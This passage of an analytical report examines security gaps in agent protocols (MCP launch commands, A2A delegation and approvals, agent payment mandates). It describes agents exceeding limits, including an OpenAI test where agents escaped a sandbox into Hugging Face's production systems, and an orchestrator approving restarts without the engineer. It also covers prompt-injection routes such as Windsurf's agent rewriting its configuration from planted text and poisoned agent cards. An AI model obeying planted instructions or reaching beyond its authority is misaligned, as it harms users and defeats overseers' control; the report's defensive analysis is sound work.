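The second dispute concerns servers that run on the same machine as the host. To start one, the host reads a configuration entry containing a command, such as one that runs a Python program. MCP's official kit passes the command to the operating system and then exchanges messages with the new program over a channel called stdio. The kit does not check what the command does, so anyone who can change the configuration can run any program on that machine.

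In April 2026 the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which describes four ways for outsiders to do this. Some agent platforms let visitors add a server through a web page. Others filtered the commands inadequately. In the coding editor Windsurf, planted text could lead the AI agent to rewrite its own configuration. An attacker could also offer a malicious server through a marketplace. OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms, and nine of the eleven marketplaces it tried accepted a malicious test entry.

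The marketplace result shows more about how marketplaces screen entries than about launch commands. A local server is a program, so someone who installs a hostile one runs its author's code no matter how the host launches it.

OX said "up to 200,000" installations were vulnerable and counted about 7,000 of them as publicly accessible. The larger figure is an upper estimate from a company that sells protection against the problem. OX's list of ten affected products, nearly all rated critical in severity, is firmer evidence. When OX published the list, three of the products had a patch and one carried a warning. For the other six, OX listed only that it had reported the problem.

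OX wanted the flaw fixed once, in the official kits. Its main proposal was manifest-only execution, in which a host would start only servers described in a verified file and never run arbitrary commands. It also suggested a fixed list of allowed commands, or a "dangerous mode" setting that developers would have to declare for any program that accepts arbitrary commands.

Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected". In its view, MCP's trust model treats whoever writes the configuration as trusted, so a developer who lets strangers write to it has to check what they enter. Bucknall and colleagues report that an update to MCP's security policy then clarified this position. The policy lists intentional behaviours that do not qualify as vulnerabilities, so the maintainers would presumably close a new report about unchecked launch commands.

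### A protocol flaw or a developer's duty?

The best evidence for OX's view is how many developers made the same error. Ten products, built by different teams, passed outside input to a function that runs commands. Nothing in the kit warned them that the function was dangerous. A designer who sees a mistake this often would normally change the design, even if each case could be called carelessness. Developers who saw the danger also struggled. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX bypassed both measures in a single step. A fix in the official kits would reach many products through an ordinary update, while OX's product-by-product approach took more than 30 separate disclosures.

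In Anthropic's defense, the feature is meant to start programs, and no check on the command can tell a useful local server from a harmful one. ARMO, another security company, compares MCP with Jupyter, the notebook software most data scientists use. Jupyter has started programs from configuration files since about 2015, and nobody has called that a critical vulnerability. Development containers, which set up a programmer's working environment, can run a command as soon as someone opens a folder, whereas ARMO says MCP requires at least an approval for each server and a restart of the client. On this view, the fault lies with web platforms that gave the public access to a setting meant for the machine's owner.

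MCP's maintainers had also acted before OX's report. According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), the update requires clients to show the exact command and get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server. This protects a person at their own computer who reads the command. It does little for a web platform, where the person entering the command may be the attacker and the command runs on the platform's machines.

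ARMO's comparison is persuasive about the mechanism but less so about the assumption of trust. A Jupyter user's configuration usually comes from the user or an administrator. An MCP configuration may come from a marketplace, and in Windsurf's case the AI agent could edit the file after reading a stranger's text. Windsurf did not show the user what would change. An agent that takes instructions from web pages can't be trusted to write the configuration, so a trust model that relies on that file needs a rule about who may edit it.

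The three proposed remedies are not equally good. Bucknall and colleagues point out that manifest-only execution would have broken the way every existing stdio server starts. Both server authors and host developers would have had to make repairs. OX's successful attack on Flowise is evidence against relying on a simple list of allowed commands. The declared "dangerous mode" looks like the best option. It wouldn't stop a determined or careless developer, but it would warn the person writing the risky code, and it would usually require only one extra line. Anthropic's argument that developers are responsible for checking input is, if anything, a reason to give them that warning.

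Anthropic decided not to change the design, although, as Tom's Hardware noted, it had donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation the previous December. The discussion took place through private disclosure, as is normal for vulnerabilities, so affected companies had no public proposal to comment on beforehand. They then had to write the patches, and users of unpatched products remained at risk. Some companies were slow even to respond. OX reported a flaw in LangFlow, an agent-building tool owned by IBM, on 11 January, but the tool's maintainers did not directly acknowledge the report until 18 March.

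OX could not formally appeal the answer, but it could publish its findings, and Anthropic did not object when told it would. Anyone can still propose a change to the specification. A Model Context Protocol page on the project's working groups lists the isolation of local servers as the transports group's responsibility, so the design may still change.

### What the internet's history suggests

Bucknall and colleagues argue that securing a protocol takes more work the longer its designers postpone it. Their first example is the early internet, whose users were mostly academics who knew and trusted one another. One text from the period argued against strong defences among scholars because such defences would also obstruct the exchange of information. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, roughly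 a tenth of those online. Around the same time, Steve Bellovin showed that TCP/IP had no way to verify where a message came from, so an attacker could pose as a trusted machine.

Engineers then spent decades adding protections to a network that already worked without them. The table gives the adoption figures that Bucknall and colleagues collected.

| Technology | What it adds | Adoption | Main obstacle |
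|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS (standardised in 2000) | Encrypted web traffic | Half of the most popular sites still unencrypted by default in 2017 | Costly certificates, difficult setup |
| IPv6 (1998) | A new address system | About 50% of internet users in 2026 | Not compatible with the old system |
| DNSSEC (2005) | Signatures on the directory that turns names into addresses | Below 10% in 2026 | Little benefit until others adopt it |
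| RPKI | Checks on which network may announce a route | About 50%, reached only recently | Coordination between organisations |

IPv6 is the weakest of the four examples because its main purpose was to provide more addresses, not security. It does show how slowly a network upgrades when the new version is incompatible with the old one. DNSSEC and RPKI fit the argument better. Their technology worked, but an organisation that adopted early paid the full cost and got little protection until others followed.

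Bucknall and colleagues attribute the eventual spread of HTTPS to three changes. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates through a much simpler process. Browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes came within a few years of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The federal rule can't have been sufficient, because many popular sites were still unencrypted the year after its deadline. The card industry's earlier requirement to encrypt payments had a similarly limited reach, since for years most sites used encryption for little else.

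For MCP, Bucknall and colleagues suggest free automated scanning of servers, kits that alert users to unverified servers, and certification requirements from large companies or government agencies. These measures suit the registration flaw fairly well, because an authorization server that supports DCR advertises this publicly, so a host could warn its user much as a browser does. They are less suited to the launch-command problem, because outsiders can't see whether a web platform passes a visitor's input to the kit. The closest equivalent to a browser warning there would be a safer default in the kit, which OX asked for.

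The registration flaw only partly supports the claim about late security. The maintainers recommended DCR in March 2025, demoted it eight months later and deprecated it after sixteen months, which is very fast compared with HTTPS. Operators still have to change thousands of servers, which is slower, but their incentives are better than they were for DNSSEC. An operator who restricts registration protects that server's users immediately, whatever other operators do, and the main drawback is losing applications that haven't yet published a metadata document.

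The launch-command dispute fits the argument more closely, because a fix that would have been easy in November 2024 would now disrupt every local server. But Anthropic said it refused because of its view of who should be trusted, and it might have given the same answer when MCP had few users. Bucknall and colleagues say they have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that MCP has one.

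MCP differs from the internet in other ways too. It gained tens of thousands of servers in 15 months, while the internet took around two decades to reach a similar number of hosts, so MCP's maintainers have had far less time to correct mistakes before many people depended on the protocol. But the maintainers can change a default for many developers at once by updating the official kits.

More fundamentally, engineers already had working technology for all four internet upgrades and mainly needed people to adopt it, but nobody yet has a reliable way to stop a language model from following planted instructions. Manifest-only execution would have limited which programs Windsurf's agent could start after reading a hostile page, but the agent could still have misused the tools it already had.

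## Delegated authority in the Agent2Agent protocol

In MCP, one host sits between the user and every tool, so a single program can ask for consent. Agent2Agent (A2A) has no such central program. An agent can hand work to another company's agent, which can hand part of it to a third, and each transfer puts more software between the person and the action. Version 1.0 of A2A, which the maintainers froze on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare, includes a standard way for an agent to stop and request permission, but leaves others to define what an approval means.

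### What one agent can know about another

The A2A Project's specification requires every A2A server to make an Agent Card available, and the card can state which permissions a caller needs for each skill. The publisher writes everything on the card, and a client often has little other information to rely on.

Ghumare describes two attacks on cards, both of which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that the work goes to the attacker. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or example prompts, which the client then passes to its own model.

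A2A uses digital signatures to detect tampering with an agent card. The publisher puts the card into a fixed form, with the fields in a set order and no spare spaces, before signing it with a private key. The client rebuilds the same form and uses the matching public key to check the signature. If someone changed the address after signing, the check fails. But under the specification, publishers MAY sign cards and clients SHOULD check a signature before trusting a card, so a client can conform to A2A and still send work to whoever published an unsigned card.

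A valid signature on an Agent Card doesn't prove who published it. The signature can include a link to the public key, so an impostor can sign a false card and link to their own key. The client needs an independent reason to trust that key, such as a list of known providers. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, describes one solution in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). Its Agent Badge is a signed credential that contains the card and names the organisation that issued it. AGNTCY points out that verifying a badge shows where a card came from, and that whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision.

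Once work starts, opaque execution means that the client can follow a task only through its state. An active task is "submitted" or "working". An interrupted one is "input required" or "auth required", and a finished one is "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". A ninth state, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder. A task is marked "working" whether the agent is reading a log file or deleting a database.

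The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* justifies opacity as consistent with ordinary web security, where a caller never sees the inside of the service it calls. That is true, but the caller of an ordinary web service chooses the operation, whereas an A2A client describes a goal and leaves the other agent to choose the operations.

### One repair in three hops

In AGNTCY's example, an on-call engineer asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to find out why an online shop's checkout has slowed down and to fix the problem if that's safe. The orchestrator opens Task A, finds a specialist agent, checks its card and sends it a message. The specialist opens Task B, reads logs through an MCP server and finds that restarting a production service called `payments-api` would fix the checkout.

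The table follows the authority from the engineer to the restart, assuming that the developers use only the standard fields.

| Hop | What the messages carry | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer to orchestrator | The request in ordinary words, the engineer's login, an identifier for Task A | "If that's safe" has no machine-readable form, so no program can check it |
| Orchestrator to specialist | The orchestrator's version of the request, the orchestrator's login, an identifier for Task B | The engineer's identity and exact words, unless the orchestrator repeats them |
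| Specialist to MCP server | The name of the restart tool, the name of the service, the specialist's token | The reason for the restart, both task identifiers, the orchestrator and the engineer |

Every A2A message has a role, either "user" or "agent", and "user" means whichever party is acting as the client. The orchestrator's message to the specialist therefore has the role "user", as the engineer's message did, although no person wrote it.

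The exact operation appears only at the last hop, where the operator of the MCP server can see that the specialist is requesting a restart of `payments-api`, but not why. The engineer knows why the work started but has not yet heard about the restart.

### How a request for permission travels back

Suppose the company has a rule that a human must approve restarts in production, so the MCP server blocks the call. A2A lets the agents pass the problem back up:

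1. The specialist moves Task B to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. It MUST normally attach an explanation, such as "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval."
2. The orchestrator can't give this approval, so it moves Task A to the same state.
3. The engineer sees the request next to the job they originally delegated, and approves it.
4. The company's login system issues a credential to the specialist, which repeats the call.

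The credential should go straight to the specialist through a secure channel, because every agent on the way could read it if it went back through the A2A messages. The specification allows the A2A route by agreement, but recommends tying the credential to the agent that needs it and encrypting anything sensitive.

The "auth-required" state improves on a chain in which the specialist agent either has a powerful credential from the start or fails. AGNTCY credits version 1.0 with introducing the state, though MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* already uses an "auth-required" reply under version 0.3.

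However, A2A does not guarantee that a person makes the decision. A client that receives the request may pass it up, but it may also contact another agent or fulfil the request itself. An orchestrator with a broad credential could therefore approve the restart without telling the engineer and still conform to the protocol. Not every description of the state mentions approval, either. The specification gives "human approval before a destructive action" as an example of its use, while Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, says it means that "authentication is required to proceed". Authentication establishes who someone is, so a developer who read only this definition might build only a login prompt.

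The records are also unreliable. The agent that runs a task decides which messages to keep in its history, and clients MUST NOT rely on that agent to keep the important ones unless the two sides have separately agreed on this. If the restart goes wrong, the company may be unable to recover the explanation the engineer read before approving it.

### What the approval covers

Suppose the engineer approves the restart at 14:22 and the service fails again at 14:40. May the specialist restart the service a second time? May it also restart the database if that turns out to be the real cause? How can the engineer withdraw the approval?

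A new section of the A2A specification, 7.6.4, states that the protocol "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the approval, as quoted by AGNTCY. The agent's developers, the credential's issuer or the designers of an A2A extension have to define them. Under the same section, an agent MUST NOT treat the move to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` as permission in itself. It also must not assume that a credential it received for one request covers later messages on the same task, unless the developers, the issuer or an extension have provided for that.

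In August 2026 this section was still a draft. The text of version 1.0.0 ends at section 7.6.3, and AGNTCY's guide distinguishes the released text from the working draft. Ghumare's guide, published a week later, presents both prohibitions simply as what "the spec says", so its readers could easily believe that version 1.0 includes them. A developer who follows only the release will find no rule against reusing the 14:22 approval at 14:40.

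The engineer can try to cancel the task, but the specification doesn't guarantee that cancelling works. Cancelling the task is also separate from revoking the credential, so if the issuer made the credential valid for a day, the specialist can probably still use it after the task ends.

A2A is much stricter about access to the tasks themselves. An agent MUST check the caller's permissions on every operation and may list only the tasks that the caller is allowed to see. The maintainers set firm rules on who may read about the restart but left permission for the restart itself unspecified.

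To show why this gap matters, AGNTCY cites an OpenAI test in which agents assigned a security benchmark escaped their sandbox through an unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY blames authority that belongs to the agent rather than to the task. The test shows that an agent with a legitimate goal can find an illegitimate way to reach it, but it is weaker evidence for narrower credentials, because an agent that breaks out through a software flaw is not using authority anyone gave it. The more ordinary checkout case supports AGNTCY's point better, because a specialist with a permanent right to restart services could restart the wrong one without exploiting any flaw.

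### Why no field names the operation

An approval rule has to match something in the request. An MCP tool call includes the tool's name, so an administrator can write a rule for that name. An A2A message has fields for its identifiers, role, content, metadata, extensions and related tasks, but none for the requested operation, so the specialist has to infer the operation from the text.

Each skill on an A2A Agent Card has an identifier and can have its own permission requirements. But as AGNTCY points out, that identifier never appears in a request. Under the specification, a server may consider the "specific skills requested" when it authorises a caller, but the caller has no standard way to state which skill it is requesting.

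The omission follows from the protocol's purpose. Neither the engineer nor the orchestrator asked for a restart, because nobody knew one was needed until the specialist had read the logs. To name each operation in advance, the orchestrator would need to know the specialist's tools and have a fair idea of the diagnosis, which would leave little reason to use a specialist. Opaque execution spares the client this work, but a company that wants to control the A2A hop then has only prose to check. It could have a language model classify the prose, but the model might misread it, as Anthropic's classifier sometimes did.

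A field could still specify the general kind of work, such as diagnosis or repair, because the orchestrator has that information when it delegates the task. The specialist's operator could then apply different rules to each kind.

### Refusing, then and now

The specialist can also decline the whole job by moving its task to "rejected". According to Google Cloud's reference, it may do so at the start or once it determines that it "can't or won't proceed". It can attach a message to the status, but the format doesn't require a reason or provide a code for one.

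The older agent language FIPA-ACL did more to explain refusals. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, the group behind it, published the final definitions of its message types in 2002. A "refuse" message contained the action that the sender would not perform and a statement of the reason. In the group's example, an agent refuses to reserve a ticket from London to Munich because the customer's account has insufficient funds. The receiving program could read "insufficient funds" as a logical statement about a particular account and, for instance, try another account.

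A2A uses the same "rejected" state whether an agent is unable or unwilling to do a job. A specialist agent may reject a job because it has no access to the right servers, because its owner's policy forbids changes during a sale, or because its model judges the request harmful. An orchestrator that receives only "rejected" may try the next specialist in the catalogue. This is reasonable if the problem was access, but if the request was harmful, the orchestrator ends up asking one agent after another until one accepts.

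The reason given in a FIPA refusal was useful only if both agents had the same vocabulary, and the standard didn't guarantee that the receiver would understand it. Modern agents can read a reason in plain English. A2A could also add three or four machine-readable codes for refusals, such as "no access", "against policy" and "unsafe", without needing a full logic or a shared theory of the world. It already has codes for technical errors such as a missing task or an unsupported version.

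The protocol defines the engineer's own refusal just as loosely. A client may send a message to "negotiate, correct, or reject" an authorisation request, but there is no standard "denied" reply. There is also no rule on what the specialist must do next, so it could end the task or look for another way to fix the checkout.

### A scorecard for five protocols

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, found that such gaps go well beyond A2A. They read the specifications of five protocols and checked each for six features that they consider necessary for groups of agents to govern themselves:

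- membership, meaning rules for admitting and removing participants
- deliberation, or structured argument
- voting
- preservation of dissent, so that minority views stay in the record
- human escalation, meaning conditions and mechanisms for sending a decision to a person
- audit, meaning a tamper-evident log from which someone could reconstruct the decision.

A protocol earned two points for full support of a feature and one for partial support, so the maximum was 12.

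| Protocol | Purpose | Partial support for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Delegation | Membership | 1 |
| ACP, from IBM | Structured messages between agents | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | Routing between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004, an Ethereum proposal | Identity and reputation records on a blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

No protocol fully supported any of the six features, but the scores depend heavily on which features were chosen. Kang and Diponegoro drew theirs from sources that include the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings, and they acknowledge that other traditions might yield a different list. Their main example is a committee of five agents that votes by sealed ballot on whether a system design meets compliance rules. An engineer who asks an agent to repair a checkout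 doesn't need a vote. For this kind of delegation, only human escalation and audit matter much, and a protocol that fully supported those two features but none of the other four would score 4 out of 12.

Kang and Diponegoro's score of zero for A2A on human escalation looks wrong. They write that A2A has no mechanism for escalating to human authority. They consider the possibility of sending a task to an agent with a person behind it, but they don't discuss `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` in their assessment of A2A. The specification had listed human approval as a use for that state two months before the release of version 1.0.1, the version they examined. They define partial support as having some of what a feature requires. A2A has a mechanism, but it doesn't specify when an agent must use it, and the mechanism doesn't always reach a person. That seems to deserve one point, which would raise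 A2A's total to 2.

They could reply that the state is a request for a credential rather than an escalation, much as they discounted MCP's questions to users as requests for input. That objection is somewhat persuasive when the agent only needs a login token, but much less so when the specialist is waiting for a human to allow a restart.

The separate score for ACP is also odd, since Ghumare reports that IBM's protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. The audit finding is probably the most useful. Kang and Diponegoro found that no protocol had a record designed for reconstructing a decision, and that any support for audit came from the underlying technology, such as the permanence of a blockchain. A2A's unreliable task history is consistent with that finding.

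### Proposals for carrying authority down the chain

Engineers have proposed several ways to preserve what the three hops lose. The most established is token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693. A program trades one access token for another that names both the person and the program acting for them. If that program delegates further, the next exchange adds another layer. AGNTCY combines this with the missing details of the approval in a sample credential. Simplified, and with readable names, it would look like this for the restart:

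```json
{
  "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "exp": 1786459927,
  "act": {
    "sub": "specialist-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "orchestrator-agent"}
  },
  "a2a": {"taskId": "task-B"},
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["restart"],
    "datatypes": ["service:payments-api"]
  }]
}
```

The `sub` at the top identifies the engineer, on whose behalf the agents act. The outer `act` identifies the specialist, which is using the token now, and the inner one identifies the orchestrator that gave it the task. The last block allows one action on one service, and the token expires half an hour after the request. The MCP server could check nearly all of this without interpreting the conversation that led to it. AGNTCY does not issue such tokens yet, and its working group is still writing the format.

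Under RFC 8693, a server deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the main contents of the token and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are listed for information only. If the company distrusts the orchestrator, which is an earlier actor, the server can't refuse the restart for that reason under the standard rules, though investigators could later see that the orchestrator was involved.

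Transaction tokens, a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, carry facts about the original request through a series of internal services, which cannot alter those facts. The tokens work within a single trust domain, typically one company, so they would suit the checkout example if the company ran every agent itself. Each token must state the purpose of the transaction, and an IETF draft that adapts the tokens to A2A fills this field with the A2A task identifier. An investigator could use the identifier to find the task, but a server cannot determine from "task-B" whether a restart fits the transaction's purpose, because the identifier does not name an operation.

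Other draft proposals on the IETF's site address particular gaps. Anyone may submit one, so they represent their authors' views rather than the IETF's.

- IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would let a token list the kinds of action that need human approval. The rule could then travel with the credential, although a server would still have to apply it.
- IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026) sets permissions for a group of agents working on one task. No member can have broader permissions than the group, and the limits include a maximum number of uses. A limit of one would settle the question of the second restart.
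- IETF's *AAP* (2026), a separate proposal despite the name, combines short-lived grants with a way to announce a revocation to other organisations within a fixed time.
- Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, defines a new authorisation protocol for agents, with rules for governing them in a separate layer.

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) instead has the agent work out all the permissions a job will need and request them together at the start, which spares the user repeated prompts. Given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped reading prompts, fewer prompts could well mean more careful decisions. But the method needs a predictable job. In the checkout example, the engineer would have to approve, before anyone knew the cause, every repair that might be needed, and the specialist would have the broad authority that the other drafts try to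 avoid.

The remaining route is an A2A extension, an optional addition that an agent announces on its card. AGNTCY proposes one in which the orchestrator declares the skill, actions and resources it expects the work to involve. The declaration may only narrow what the orchestrator was already allowed to request, since a caller could otherwise grant itself new powers by declaring them. If the orchestrator declares only a diagnosis, the specialist has to stop before any restart. The weakness is that a developer who wants to avoid interruptions can have the orchestrator declare every action it is allowed to request, and then the declaration restricts nothing.

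Kang and Diponegoro observed in June that nobody had yet written a governance extension for A2A, though work had already begun in the narrower area of approvals. The A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), whose repository dates from 14 May, would let agents use verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements, to answer authorisation requests during a task. The project labels it experimental.

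### The case for leaving authorisation outside

The A2A maintainers treat a remote agent as an ordinary business application. Companies already have systems that record who may restart a production server, along with staff who maintain them and auditors who understand them. A separate permission system inside A2A would duplicate these records, and the two sets of records would eventually conflict. The owner of a resource is also in the best position to protect it. The MCP server has to make its own check that the restart is allowed, because the agents' messages to each other could be false.

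Standardising too early is also risky, as MCP's maintainers found with Dynamic Client Registration. The drafts above disagree on basic matters, such as whether a person should approve a whole job or each step. If A2A's maintainers had picked one for version 1.0, thousands of developers might now be building on the wrong choice, whereas an extension can fail without breaking anything else.

These arguments work best inside one company. If the engineer, the agents and the payment service all depend on the same login system, the administrator can decide what an approval means for all of them. But A2A exists largely to connect agents from different organisations, where the gap causes trouble. MuleSoft's product reads the extra token from a particular place inside the A2A message, while a Rust software kit on Docs.rs has its own fields for the login address, the permissions and the explanation.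 Both designs are reasonable, but an agent built for one could not automatically interpret a request from the other. Putting the token in the message, as MuleSoft does, also goes against the default advice in version 1.0.

The maintainers could standardise the form of an approval without deciding who may give one. They could define common fields for the action, the resource, the expiry time and the place to check for revocation, and leave each company to set its own policy. OAuth has worked this way for years. The standard defines how a token expresses its scopes, and each service decides what the scopes are. The decision would probably fall to A2A's technical steering committee, whose members, according to DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol*, come from Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon's cloud division, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Microsoft and Cisco sell identity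 systems that companies use to fill this gap, so they have relevant expertise but less reason to standardise approvals quickly.

Until the committee or a successful extension settles the format, the issuer of the credential decides what the engineer's approval means. If the specialist belongs to an outside supplier, the engineer may have no way to find out what the approval means before giving it.

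## Payment protocols and who bears the loss

A2A doesn't specify what an approval covers, but before a shop hands over goods, it wants to know whether it can keep the money. Since 2025, Google, Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe have each published a way for agents to pay. These schemes provide better evidence of what a buyer agreed to, but who pays for an agent's mistake still depends mostly on card networks, contracts and courts.

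### Four schemes and their owners

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It centres on the mandate, a signed record of what a buyer authorised an agent to buy. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, commented that the donation also helps Google stay embedded in the field. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing the payment specifications. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the group will evaluate and develop AP2, so the eventual standard may differ from it.

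Stripe and OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which covers checkout. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page also credits Meta as a builder. The agent opens a checkout session, the seller returns the items and total, and the agent completes the order with a payment token instead of card details. ACP's first use was Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, which OpenAI soon moved away from (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026).

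Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, uses signed web requests to let shops recognise approved agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, is a commercial programme that registers agents and issues them card tokens. Mastercard has kept the programme but given FIDO a related framework, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to work with AP2.

| Scheme | Version | Who controls it | Who bears a loss |
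|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | 0.2, April 2026 | Google's repository, with standards work moving to FIDO | Left to payment networks |
| ACP | 2026-04-17 | OpenAI and Stripe | Seller handles refunds and chargebacks |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Published October 2025 | Visa | Left to Visa's network rules |
| Agent Pay | A programme, not a versioned specification | Mastercard | Left to Mastercard's network rules |

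The ACP version is the one that SumUp's *Go SDK for the Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2026) lists as stable.

Visa and Mastercard also both work with OpenAI. PYMNTS reported Visa's partnership in June (*Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce*, 2026) and Mastercard's in November (*Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026). On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for its Pro subscribers in the US, with American Express as a third partner. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026), so for now the buyer is always present. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

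### How AP2 works when the buyer is present

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for a flight from Lisbon to Berlin on Friday 12 March 2027, for at most 400 euros. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the purchase in roughly these steps:

1. The agent finds a flight, and the airline returns a signed checkout with the ticket and the price.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the airline and covers the ticket. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and is for the companies that move the money. Both contain the same hash, a short fingerprint of the airline's checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to another order.
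3. A "trusted surface" shows the buyer both mandates. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model that could misstate the details.
4. The buyer approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
5. The buyer's digital wallet, or another "credential provider", checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token.
6. The airline compares the Checkout Mandate with its own checkout, its payment processor charges the card, and both return signed receipts.

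Because the mandate is split in two, the card network need not learn which flight the buyer chose. But AP2's engineers concede that a traditional online checkout can often replace this procedure, since the buyer sees the final order there too. The mandates matter more when the buyer is not there to review the order.

### How it works when the buyer is absent

In this mode the buyer signs "open" mandates, which contain limits but no particular order. The agent later finds a flight and signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key. The airline and the wallet receive both sets and check that the closed ones stay within the limits. A simplified open Payment Mandate for the flight would look like this:

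```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 40000},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": [{"id": "airline_1", "name": "Example Air"}]},
    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open Checkout Mandate)"}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "(the agent's public key)"},
  "exp": 1796428800
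}
```

The `cnf` entry ties the mandate to one agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it. The `exp` entry sets when the mandate expires, which AP2 recommends making as early as the job allows.

The buyer's 400-euro limit is written as 40,000 because AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents. However, the documentation's example gives a maximum of 100.50. If one developer writes the limit in cents and another developer's software reads it as euros, the limit becomes 40,000 euros.

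A bigger problem is that the protocol lacks standard versions of some limits a buyer may want to set. For checkouts, version 0.2 defines only a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items. For payments, it defines eight limits, including the amount, the payee, the card and the payment date. It has no standard limit for the travel date or for whether the ticket is refundable.

An airline could get round this in two ways. It could give every dated flight and fare its own item number, so that the buyer can approve a list of only refundable flights on 12 March, but the agent then has to find those flights before the buyer leaves. Or it could define a new "travel date" limit. AP2 sensibly requires software that doesn't recognise a limit to treat that limit as failed, and the seller can then bring the buyer back to approve the exact order.

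Version 0.1 of AP2 described an Intent Mandate that could include refundability and a "prompt playback", the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary words. The defined fields of version 0.2 include neither. A program can reliably check the limits in version 0.2, but not a paragraph of English. However, the playback would have been good evidence that the buyer asked for 12 March.

### What each signature proves

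| Signature | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's, on the checkout | The airline offered this ticket at this price | Whether it is the flight the buyer wanted |
| Buyer's, on a closed mandate | Someone using the buyer's credential approved this exact order | Whether the buyer noticed the date |
| Buyer's, on an open mandate | Someone using the buyer's credential approved these limits | Whether the buyer would have approved this flight |
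| Agent's, on a closed mandate | Software holding the agent's key chose this order | Whether planted text influenced the choice |
| Agent provider's, in place of the buyer's | The provider vouches that the buyer approved | Whether the buyer in fact did |

The main concern is the last row, the "trusted agent provider" model that AP2 allows. In this model, the company behind the agent obtains the buyer's consent on its own screen, then signs mandates with its own key. AP2 requires the provider to keep that key away from the agent. This is simple because the buyer needs no digital credential, but it makes the signature a statement by a company that may itself be at fault.

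Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a payment processor's guide for merchants, goes too far in promising "cryptographic certainty" that the agent is authorised to act. A signature can show that a particular key signed a particular text and that nobody has changed the text since. Whether the agent is authorised also depends on who controls the key and what appeared on the screen.

### What the texts leave to card networks

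When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card can take the money back from the merchant's bank through a chargeback. The merchant may contest this with evidence, and if the banks can't agree, the card network decides under its own rules. When someone buys online with a stolen card number, the merchant usually bears the loss. But if the merchant used 3-D Secure, where the bank asks its customer to confirm an online payment, the issuing bank usually bears it.

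A mandate could work similarly, but only if a network changes its rules to provide for this. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how to verify mandates as evidence, but puts dispute resolution, how long to keep the records, and how to retrieve them outside its scope.

Version 0.1 gave more detail, including a table of common failures and the evidence for each. Among them were "mispicks" made with and without the user's approval. AP2's engineers described the table as "not a binding contract of any kind", because each network sets its own liability terms. They also hoped that liability would nearly always fall on "a real-world entity (user, merchant or issuer)", a list that omits the company that built the agent. An AI agent was to be accountable only where one of its important decisions proved wrong, and since software has no money, its provider would presumably have to pay.

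ACP is clearer about who handles refunds and chargebacks. In OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, the seller is the merchant of record, the business that takes the payment and appears on the card statement, so the seller handles them and OpenAI does not. Card payments already work this way, so buyers know where to complain. But the seller may also have to bear the loss from a mistake by ChatGPT. ACP's payment tokens come with an allowance that caps the amount, but the seller receives no equivalent of AP2's buyer-signed mandate to defend itself with.

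### A 390-euro ticket for the wrong day

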